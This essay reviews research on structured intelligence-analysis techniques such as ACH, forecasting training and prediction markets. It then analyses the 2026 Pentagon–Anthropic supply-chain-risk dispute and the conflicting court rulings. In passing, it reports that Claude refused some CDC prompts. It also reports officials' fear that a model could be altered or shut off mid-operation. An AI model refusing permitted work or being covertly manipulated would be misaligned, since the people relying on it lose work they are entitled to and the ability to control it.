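The researchers then measured how strongly people's belief in an explanation predicted how favourably they rated the next batch of evidence for it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among people without analysis experience, the figure was 0.77 for those working unaided and 0.19 for ACH users. Among former or current analysts, it was 0.18 unaided and 0.30 with ACH, which is not a reliable difference. ACH therefore seemed to reduce bias among novices but not among professionals, who showed less bias even when working unaided.

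The result for novices rests on seven people who used ACH and five who did not. ACH users also rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all 60 at the end, so the non-users' ratings could reflect what they had come to believe by then. The researchers found no sign of this among the experienced participants, but they could not check it properly among the novices. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could not show whether ACH made anyone more accurate.

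### Fifty working analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested accuracy with a puzzle that had a correct answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average, to two groups. One group took a half-day ACH course before the puzzle and had to use the method. The other took the course afterwards and could use any approach.

The puzzle concerned a captured man who belonged to one of four invented tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population: Acanda 5%, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45%. They also knew how common twelve traits were in each tribe and which of those traits the man had. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of Conda and Dengo people but only 10% of Acanda and Bango people.

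If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. The traits alone would make Acanda the most likely tribe, at 36%, with Conda just behind at 33%. Acanda drops to last place once the population shares are included, because so few people are Acanda.

The researchers published the analysts' final answers in one paper and their written working in another, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019). The table combines the two.

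| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Average error for each tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Analysts who used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Analysts who chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Analysts whose conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Match between ratings of the traits' usefulness and their real usefulness (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.17 |

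ACH users did slightly worse on the first two measures, but chance alone would produce gaps that large about one time in seven. The gap in the use of population shares is much harder to attribute to chance, and it has an obvious cause. Heuer's matrix compares pieces of evidence, and an analyst who fills it in as taught may never ask how common each explanation was beforehand. The June matrix also treated all five explanations as equally likely at the start, for convenience. A reader who thinks that governments often improvise and seldom retaliate should instead start by treating improvisation as more likely than retaliation.

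The analysts who learned ACH were much better at judging which traits were useful, but their answers were no more accurate. In the control group, people who judged the traits well also tended to give better probabilities. In the ACH group the two skills were unrelated, perhaps because analysts using ACH are taught to add up the evidence against each tribe and discard the evidence for it.

Neither group did well. An analyst who assigned 25% to every tribe would have had an average error of 13.5 points, about half that of the ACH users.

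Defenders of ACH can object that few people in this trial really used it. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts counted contrary evidence alone, as the method requires, while 19 also counted supporting evidence. In the control group, 16 of the 25 analysts drew a matrix unprompted. The trial therefore compared ACH as newly trained analysts practise it with whatever structure other analysts devise themselves. That comparison is what an agency needs to decide whether to pay for the course, but it provides little evidence of how well a strict user would do.

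### Tests with messier evidence

Real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 Canadian graduates played police analysts deciding whether people caught painting graffiti were gang members or street artists. Each case file held a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants, graded on the Admiralty code.

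Before seeing any cases, participants converted the labels into probabilities. On average they gave 83% to a claim graded A1, 59% to C3 and 44% to F3. The researchers could then calculate what each participant should conclude from their own figures. For example, a participant might take "likely" to mean 75%, F3 to mean 55% and A1 to mean 95%. According to the background check, the suspect is "likely" to be a street artist. The F3 informant agrees, but the A1 informant says he is in a gang. The odds that he is an artist start at 3 to 1, rise to about 3.7 to 1 with the F3 report, and fall by a factor of 19 to about 0.19 to 1 with the A1 report. This participant should therefore conclude that he is 84% likely to be in the gang.

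ACH users came no closer to these answers than people working unaided. Both groups were far too cautious. The probabilities implied by their own figures were on average 33 percentage points away from an even chance, but the probabilities they gave were only 13 points away.

The six cases also formed mirrored pairs, in which the same evidence pointed the opposite way, so a consistent judge would give mirrored answers. ACH users deviated from this by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance. In ACH users' matrices, a claim as likely to be false as true also had about a third as much effect as a certain one, when it should have had none.

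In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), people playing analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less coherent afterwards, and no more accurate than a control group's. They also treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, even more so when the researchers made the overlap obvious. The two overlapping rows about the talks in the June matrix make the same mistake easy.

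Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read evidence. She did not co-author the experiments above, so her result is a useful check on them. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) found much the same with 191 law students who investigated a suspect. Students who had learned ACH and students who had only read about bias both looked mainly for evidence that could clear him, and the two groups' estimates of his guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

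The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. Because each explanation has its own column, the reader compares explanations one item of evidence at a time. Researchers gave 161 students and staff at a British university cases with two explanations and twelve items of evidence. Counting only supporting evidence would lead to explanation A, while taking account of contrary evidence would lead to B. Most people who saw the ACH layout chose A, as did most who read the same facts as text. When the researchers gave each explanation its own row instead, most people chose B.

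The same researchers gave cases of this kind to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% counted only supporting evidence and 15% counted only contrary evidence, as ACH requires. The researchers then changed how credible some of the evidence was. Almost everyone who had weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly, but only a third of those who had counted only contrary evidence did. That figure is rough because the group had about nine people. Even so, most participants were already using a more sensible method than ACH would have taught them.

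### Reviews that disagree

In 2017 Coulthart reviewed twelve structured techniques and concluded that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues called that conclusion unwarranted. The research available at the time included the 24-person Iowa experiment, a study of nine three-person student teams that all used ACH, and a study of 27 junior engineers that compared ACH with techniques designed for other purposes. Folker had earlier found that structured hypothesis testing helped military analysts with one problem but made little difference on another.

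Reviewers in 2024 found six experiments on ACH, described in seven articles. They concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, though parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel, one of the reviewers, had worked on three of the six experiments. The case against ACH therefore depends heavily on one group of researchers and their preferred kind of task, though this is no reason to doubt the data. That dependence gives extra weight to Whitesmith's experiment and the test with law students.

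The evidence that ACH improves accuracy is therefore very thin, and the evidence that it reduces accuracy is not much stronger, because most of the harmful effects were small and several could have been due to chance.

The evidence on other techniques is also mixed. Artner and colleagues cite research in which a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held. They also cite two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which writing out scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen.

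### Why a careful procedure can mislead

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) offered a general explanation for these disappointing results. Many biases come in opposite pairs, so pushing people away from one can push them into the other. Before teaching analysts to doubt themselves, for example, a trainer needs to know whether they are overconfident or underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that working intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, so more training in self-doubt would have made them worse. Moving the forecast probabilities closer to 0% or 100% after the fact removed much of the error.

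People following a dispute between a company and a government can overcorrect too. A reader who realises she has been too trusting of officials may start to believe every company denial.

Chang and colleagues also accused the agencies of "noise neglect", or worrying about shared biases while ignoring inconsistency between analysts. Breaking a problem into dozens of small ratings gives analysts more chances to differ, even though it looks rigorous.

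In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items of evidence count mildly against explanation A and three count more strongly against explanation B. ACH scores a contrary item as −1 or −2, and the analysts disagree about what deserves a −2.

| Analyst | Score for A | Score for B | Explanation that ACH favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives −2 readily | −5 | −6 | A |
| Gives −2 sometimes | −5 | −5 | Neither |
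| Gives −2 rarely | −5 | −3 | B |

The analysts do not disagree about a single fact, but the method gives them three different answers.

Heuer's rule of counting only contrary evidence can also favour a poorly supported explanation over a well supported one. An explanation with four strong items in its favour and one strong item against it scores −2. An explanation with almost nothing in its favour and one weak item against it scores −1, so it ranks higher. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Few questions in an opaque dispute can be settled by a single counterexample. For example, no single document could refute the claim that officials acted in haste, because hasty officials can still do one or two things carefully.

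### What defenders say

Supporters of the techniques value them for more than accuracy on laboratory puzzles. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that they force analysts to set out their reasoning and consider other explanations. A matrix also records the analysts' scores, so someone who learns years later that a judgement was wrong can find the score that caused it.

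Artner and colleagues at RAND found partial support for this view in a small sample of published US intelligence assessments. Those that used structured techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes, but did not always make their reasoning clear. The comparison cannot show that the techniques caused the breadth, because analysts may choose them for big open questions, which call for a broad answer anyway. Many analysts also told the researchers that the techniques take too long, though supporters replied that they save time later in editing.

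Heuer and his followers also say that a matrix helps groups to work together. The study of nine student teams suggests that who is in the group matters more. All the teams used ACH, and confirmation bias was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. If four colleagues from the same newspaper fill in a matrix, it may therefore just record the assumptions they share.

Perhaps the best defence of structured techniques is that the experiments are unrealistic. In the tribe puzzle, analysts received twelve exact percentages and a truth serum. In real work, they may have hundreds of documents, some of them false, and no list of possible answers. A matrix might help them keep track of that much material even if it doesn't help with a puzzle that fits on one page.

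Mandel and colleagues replied that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. That doesn't quite follow, since a method for organizing evidence may help only when there is a lot of it. But the Iowa experiment used 60 items, many of them conflicting, and ACH did not help the experienced analysts there. None of these experiments gave trained teams several weeks, hundreds of documents and a question with a known answer. Until someone runs such a test, outsiders can reasonably use a matrix to record their reasoning, but they have no good reason to trust the ranking it produces.

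### What has improved accuracy

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than ACH did. Their four probabilities added up to far more than 100%, which cannot be right when exactly one tribe is the answer. Mandel and colleagues corrected this by finding the nearest set of numbers that added up to 100%. If an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the correction takes 5 points off each. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each number by the total did slightly better, cutting the error to 13.

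Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the average error further, to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Averaging only three people's answers produced most of the gain from averaging. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts added nothing.

These gains look larger than they are. Writing 25% for every tribe would have given an error of 13.5 points, so correcting the sums only made the typical analyst about as accurate as someone who guessed that every tribe was equally likely. Averaging also pulls extreme answers towards the middle, which tends to reduce error when the true probabilities run from 8% to 46%. When the researchers averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not do, so the analysts did know something about which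 tribes were more likely.

Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. Averaging the six versions of the June matrix would put haste at 34%, but those versions share nearly all their scores, so any error they have in common would remain. Averaging tables that three people filled in separately, before talking to each other, would cancel out much more of the error. In Karvetski and colleagues' experiment, averages of people's answers were more accurate before they used ACH than after, and the gap grew with the number of people averaged.

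Short training in probability has also helped. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes four yearly forecasting tournaments, sponsored by US intelligence agencies, between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers chose from a pool of 100 to 150 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to a training course of less than an hour or to a control group.

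The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, adjust their estimates in proportion to new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. Later versions added advice on political institutions and on reviewing past forecasts. The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. In the version they used, scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

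Trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's in each of the four years. This is a modest gain, since always giving 62% instead of 60% to the outcome that occurs improves a forecaster's score by roughly 10%, from 0.32 to about 0.29. But the training took less than an hour, and the gain lasted for months on real questions that nobody could answer in advance.

The forecasters were volunteers, two-thirds of them with some graduate education, and the analysis covered only those who answered more than 30 questions in a year. The course may do less for people who don't enjoy forecasting. The researchers also could not tell which part of the course had worked. Part of the first year's training closely resembled what intelligence agencies already taught, so the result does not clearly show that training in probability works better than structured techniques.

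Training can also make people's choices more consistent with their own probability estimates. In a 2015 study, Mandel gave intelligence analysts eight problems, and only 53% chose the explanation they had rated more probable every time. After a short lesson in Bayes' rule that used tree diagrams with counts of cases, 83% did.

### Forecasting the Pentagon's deadline

Forecasting requires a question with a definite answer and a date, and there were several in the disputes of 2026. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anyone following the talks could have estimated the chance that Anthropic would accept and written it down, or traded on it in a prediction market. If a contract in such a market pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%.

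Anthropic refused on the 26th. Three hypothetical forecasters who had put the chance of acceptance at 10%, 40% and 70% would have Brier scores of 0.02, 0.32 and 0.98. The first did best, but one result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. The first gave refusal a 90% chance and the third gave it 30%, a likelihood ratio of only 3. An observer who initially favored neither of those two should now be 75% confident in the first.

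A market price would also have depended on the wording of the question. Suppose a contract paid out if the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk by the end of February. Hegseth announced the designation on X on 27 February but didn't make the formal determination until 3 March. A trader could have predicted the Pentagon's behaviour correctly and still lost money if the rules required a formal finding. An outsider needs to read the contract's settlement rules before treating its price as a forecast.

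There is some evidence that prediction markets beat ordinary analysis. Stastny and Lehner found in 2018 that forecasts in a classified market for US intelligence analysts were substantially more accurate than forecasts made on the same questions by the usual methods. But the participants had volunteered, so they were probably more comfortable with numbers than their colleagues. They also learned promptly when they had been wrong.

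A prediction market can't settle why Lutnick issued the June order, because the answer will never become official. Forecasts can still test beliefs about motive indirectly. The controls, for example, ended after 18 days. A reader who thought on 12 June that Commerce mainly wanted to punish Anthropic should have given a low probability to their ending within three weeks, while one who thought officials had acted in haste and would welcome a way out should have given a much higher one.

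## Inferring a government's motive: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Outsiders have better evidence about why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic than about why Lutnick issued the June order, because the lawsuits produced emails, an internal memo and long rulings from two courts. The courts still disagreed about the reason. A government's motive is hard to judge partly because a government is made up of many people, who may have different purposes.

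### Who "the government" is

In a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis, later expanded into the book *Essence of Decision*, the political scientist Graham Allison described three ways to explain what a state does. Most people use what he called the rational actor model. They treat the state as a single rational person, ask what goal an action would serve, and conclude that this was the goal. In his organisational model, large agencies produce the action by following their routines. In his political model, officials who want different things bargain, and the result may be something none of them chose.

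Soviet forces shipped missiles to Cuba in secret but built the launch sites without camouflage, and American spy planes photographed them. An analyst who assumes a single rational planner made both choices has to explain why Moscow wanted the Americans to see the sites. Allison argued that the crews built the sites as they did at home, where they had never needed to hide them.

Another political scientist, Robert Jervis, concluded in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision makers usually see other states as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are. They see what the other side did, but not the quarrels, delays and accidents behind it. Jervis relied on historical examples, not a controlled test, so he could not say how often the mistake happens.

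An episode from the Vietnam War fits his description. In December 1966 Polish diplomats were arranging secret talks between the United States and North Vietnam when American aircraft bombed targets near Hanoi. President Johnson had approved the targets weeks earlier, and bad weather had delayed the attack, but the North Vietnamese could reasonably have read the raids as a message about the talks. Johnson let further raids go ahead after advisers warned him about the talks, so coincidence explains only the first ones.

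Stephen Krasner objected to Allison's approach in 1972. He argued that if routines and bargaining explain everything, nobody is responsible for anything, even though a president chooses the senior officials and can overrule them. His objection has some force here, because Trump and Hegseth were probably working together. They posted their attacks on Anthropic a little over an hour apart, and both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military.

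Below that level, the organisational model explains more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted State Department messages telling staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS" (on the president's orders). Other agencies cut off Claude within hours or days. Those officials were following an instruction, so their actions are not evidence that they thought Anthropic was dangerous.

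The political model also fits. Emil Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei the day after Hegseth's formal determination. On 17 April senior White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA began using it around then.

A claim about motive should specify whose motive it was and when they held it. "The government wanted to destroy Anthropic" covers all these people and is probably true of few of them. "Hegseth wanted military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic" is about one person, and his post on 27 February supports it.

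### From the January memo to the war

Press reports differ on several dates, so the dates here come from court documents wherever possible. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses" on a new platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

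On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI purchasing contracts, whatever the supplier, include an "any lawful use" clause. Six days later Amodei explained Anthropic's two limits in an email to Michael. He said they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the military's expertise.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed them with the New York Times on 12 February. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

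The two men met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting under oath, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was insecure. He then set the deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic still refused the clause, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

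Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. Trump banned federal use at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, and gave the military and others six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth's post followed. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

Michael's risk memo and Hegseth's formal determination followed on 2 and 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Judge Lin dated that order 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

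Claude therefore remained in military service during the war with Iran. It reportedly ran in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, which Palantir now supplies. In June Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike that had killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, and that such a use would not have breached the company's two limits. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

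According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the Washington court that it made no sense to require the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. This is a fair objection to the fear in Michael's memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, because an official who had that fear would have wanted Claude out before the fighting began.

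Continued use of Claude is much weaker evidence against a fear of future versions, the concern that the government's lawyers later emphasised. A deployed model does not change, and the military tests each new one before using it. Officials could have trusted the version they already had and distrusted the next one. They may also have had no replacement ready.

### The Pentagon's case

Anthropic trains Claude, decides much of what Claude will refuse to do, and supplies each new version. The Pentagon's best argument is that if the military plans operations around Claude, it depends on choices it can test only from the outside, even if Anthropic is not malicious.

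Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, based this argument partly on Anthropic's statements. In his opinion, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists with the case papers, he quoted Amodei describing how training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". He also quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saying that the training makes Claude respect values such as individual privacy and political freedom. A commander could reasonably ask what such a model will do when an order conflicts with its values.

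Claude had already refused prompts in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking with a supplier of the department's software, had questioned a military operation that used Claude. Katsas wrote that the dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Officials could think sabotage very unlikely and still want to change suppliers. Suppose they put the chance that Anthropic would tamper with a model at 1 in 200, and the harm in wartime at 1,000 units. The expected loss is 5 units. If switching to another supplier would mean a loss of 3 units, they should switch, even though they are 99.5% sure that Anthropic would not tamper with a model. But if a better contract would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would fall to 1 unit, so it could be sensible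 to keep negotiating with Anthropic.

There is also a democratic argument that Congress and the courts decide which military uses are lawful, and that a private company takes part of that decision away from elected officials when it adds its own limits. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

These are good reasons to change suppliers, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with the transition. But they do not explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth told contractors to end all business with the company, an instruction the government's lawyers later declined to defend.

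### How courts look for a hidden motive

American judges often have to infer motives from incomplete evidence, and outsiders can borrow some of their methods. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a developer accused a Chicago suburb of refusing to rezone land for integrated, lower-cost housing because of race. The Supreme Court listed evidence that judges should consider:

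- who bears the effect of the decision
- its historical background
- the events leading up to it
- departures from normal procedure
- departures from the reasons officials usually give weight to
- what officials said or wrote at the time

The developer lost, because the village had followed its usual procedure and a zoning policy that it had held for years.

On the same day, the Court decided *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle*, a case about an official act with more than one motive. A school board had declined to rehire a teacher, Fred Doyle, after he had made obscene gestures at students and told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress. The Court held that an employee must first show that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech.

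In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the record showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had gone looking for an agency to request it. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that officials usually have unstated motives as well, but he called Ross's stated reason contrived because it did not match how Ross had decided, and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

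The list from *Arlington Heights* was designed for racial discrimination, but it sorts the Pentagon evidence well.

| Kind of evidence | Suggests punishment | Suggests a security concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the effect | The ban reached agencies with no military role | The formal designation covered only work for the Pentagon |
| Background | The military had praised Claude, and cleared Anthropic for secret work, with both limits in place | Hegseth's January clause applied to every AI supplier |
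| Events leading up to it | The bans came the day after Amodei's public refusal | Anthropic had just rejected a term that Hegseth called essential |
| Procedure | Michael, the negotiator, wrote a risk assessment that the rules assign to the intelligence under secretary | Michael said a 2025 reorganisation had given his office that job for AI |
| Usual reasons | No document discusses milder measures, as the law requires | Hegseth certified that none were reasonably available |
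| Statements | Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael of hostility in the press | Hegseth also accused it of seeking a "veto power" over operations |

The evidence on procedure is hard for the government to explain away. The rules' drafters wanted an intelligence official to assess the risk, but the department got its assessment from the man whose negotiation had just failed. The war that began that weekend could explain why he finished it within one business day, but not why nobody asked the intelligence office for an assessment.

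The evidence in the events row is weaker than it looks on both sides. Anthropic refused the clause and criticised the department in the same statement on 26 February, so the timing cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the bans.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin applied a three-part test for retaliation. She asked whether Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, whether the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial motive for that response. She answered yes to all three, then asked the *Mt. Healthy* question of whether the government would have acted the same way without the speech, citing a later case, *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), for the rule.

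Lin relied mainly on what officials had written to determine motive. In his memo, Michael traced how Anthropic's "risk level escalated" from a manageable business negotiation to an unacceptable threat. He listed the contract limits, the alleged demand for an approval role, and the questions about a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin considered this direct evidence of motive because Michael had counted the company's press statements as part of the risk.

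It is strong evidence that publicity mattered to Michael, but most of his list has nothing to do with the press. Lin also took "strong-arm" in the two posts to mean public pressure. That is plausible, but Trump accused Anthropic of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service, which sounds at least as much like a complaint about the contract.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that the two limits had been in force for two years, and that she found no record of a supply chain concern until the talks became public. She also concluded from the lawyers' later argument about secret changes that accepting the clause would not have prevented the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum is better evidence on that point because, before anyone had sued, he told the company it could avoid the designation by accepting the clause.

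Her finding that the security reasons looked like a pretext is better supported. All but one of the documents supporting the designation dated from 2 or 3 March or from the litigation. The exception, a contractor's background report of 26 February, did not substantiate the alleged risks. The explanation also changed. On 17 March Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained under oath that it could not access a deployed model, he wrote only about the risk from updates.

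People do change their arguments when they learn they have a fact wrong, so the shift does not prove that Michael was insincere on 2 March. Lin thought officials had misunderstood the technology and that Anthropic could easily have corrected them. Officials could have both misunderstood the technology and wanted to punish Anthropic. If they already disliked the company, they had less reason to check the facts before acting.

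Lin also thought it inconsistent that officials would court Anthropic while calling it a threat. Allison's models help sort her examples. The talks about Mythos in April involved other agencies and reveal little about Hegseth's beliefs in March. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is much better evidence of his beliefs, because he made it in the same meeting as the threat to designate Anthropic. An official may want both to compel a supplier he depends on and to replace it, but he would be unlikely to compel a company to provide software that he expected it to sabotage.

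Lin distinguished the Anthropic case from one decided earlier in 2026, in which the federal appeals court for the western states upheld a Trump executive order on government unions. Talking points issued with that order contained hostile remarks, but the court found that the president would have issued it anyway. In the Anthropic case, the hostile language was in the orders themselves, and Lin found no legitimate security reason for measures so broad.

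### The Washington ruling

Four weeks later the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. The courts disagreed partly because the two statutes are worded differently.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence code, passed in 2010 | Section 4713 of the procurement code, passed in 2018 |
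| Whose acts count as a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the designation | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Evidence | The official record, plus sworn statements and Michael's 4 March email | A four-volume appendix, including Anthropic's accounts of how it trains Claude |
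| Deference | Real, but not enough without a specific reason to expect sabotage | Weighing the risks of new technology is the secretary's job |
| Notice to the company | Officials should have given it beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Why officials acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |

The words "any person" helped the government a great deal. Lin had to ask whether a cooperative American supplier could be an adversary, and she thought the idea absurd. Katsas could ask whether a company that builds limits into its product might "manipulate" how that product works, without having to call Anthropic an enemy. Anthropic agrees that it builds in limits.

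The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin considered all the measures together, as the government's lawyers agreed she should, so the posts and the ban across agencies weighed heavily in her ruling. Congress limited the Washington court's review to procurement actions under the 2018 law. A decision to stop buying a product is much easier to defend on security grounds than an instruction to its other customers.

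Katsas also summarised the speech claim differently, writing that the department had acted because Anthropic refused the clause, not because it supported more regulation of AI. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) describes the holding as a choice between contract terms and speech. But Lin's main finding concerned different speech, the company's public criticism of the department during the talks. Officials could have resented that publicity even if they did not care about Anthropic's views on regulation.

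Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. This summary almost certainly omits a "not", since the argument as written would support the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness. Her colleagues focused on the technology. Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

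Henderson's remark and her colleagues' concern address different questions, because a model can be unpredictable even if its maker is honest. If unpredictability is enough for a designation, the department could designate any AI developer, as its lawyers' concession about other "black box" models implied. But if the law requires some sign of ill intent, the department had very little evidence. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

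When Morse wrote on 20 November, the full court had still not decided Anthropic's rehearing petition. Morse predicted that it would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive, but three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The government's appeal against Lin's first injunction, issued in March, had also been on hold, at both sides' request, until the Washington decision.

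### How far to trust a claim of secrecy

Lin noted that the government had filed its entire record for the Pentagon's designation on the public docket. Outsiders can therefore read all the reasons it gave her, which they cannot do for the June order.

When the US government refuses to show evidence, its lawyers usually cite *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it to the trial judge, even in private, so the judge ruled for the widows.

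The Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three. It held that once the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, a judge should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. The report, which the Court had protected without reading, was mostly a record of negligence. It described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and the Air Force's failure to install heat shields that its own orders required. It did not describe how the secret equipment worked.

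The families went back to court alleging fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2005. It reasoned that the Air Force had not necessarily said the report described the secret equipment. Officials could have meant that details about the B-29 itself might help an enemy, which was a reasonable worry in the early Cold War.

That reading is possible, and it makes the case more useful to outside observers. An official can sincerely think a document is sensitive when it is also embarrassing, and neither the public nor a judge who never reads it can tell how much each motive mattered. *Reynolds* shows that a court's acceptance of a secrecy claim is almost no evidence about the contents of a document that no judge has read. The case became notorious because the file came out and looked bad, so it cannot show how often such claims are exaggerated.

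### What a ruling says about motive

The Washington majority decided whether the evidence could support Hegseth's finding and whether he had stayed within the law. A court can answer yes to both even if he also had a grudge. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the president's remarks about Muslims, because the order had a plausible security purpose. Just Security points out that neither this case nor the census case settles which standard judges should use when officials invoke national security and the record suggests a pretext. Lin and the Washington majority could therefore disagree in good faith.

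An early court ruling may be weak evidence of a government's motive. In April, Judge Henderson joined her colleagues in refusing to suspend the designation, mainly because of the war, but in September she voted to strike it down. Reading the April order as a verdict on Hegseth's reasons would therefore have misrepresented at least her view.

Lin's ruling also has limits as evidence of motive. The last step of the retaliation test required the government to prove that it would have acted even without a retaliatory motive, and its failure to prove this does not show that it would not have. Lin also attributed a single motive to "Defendants", who included Hegseth and more than a dozen agencies, although she carefully distinguished between the agencies when deciding which had acted unlawfully.

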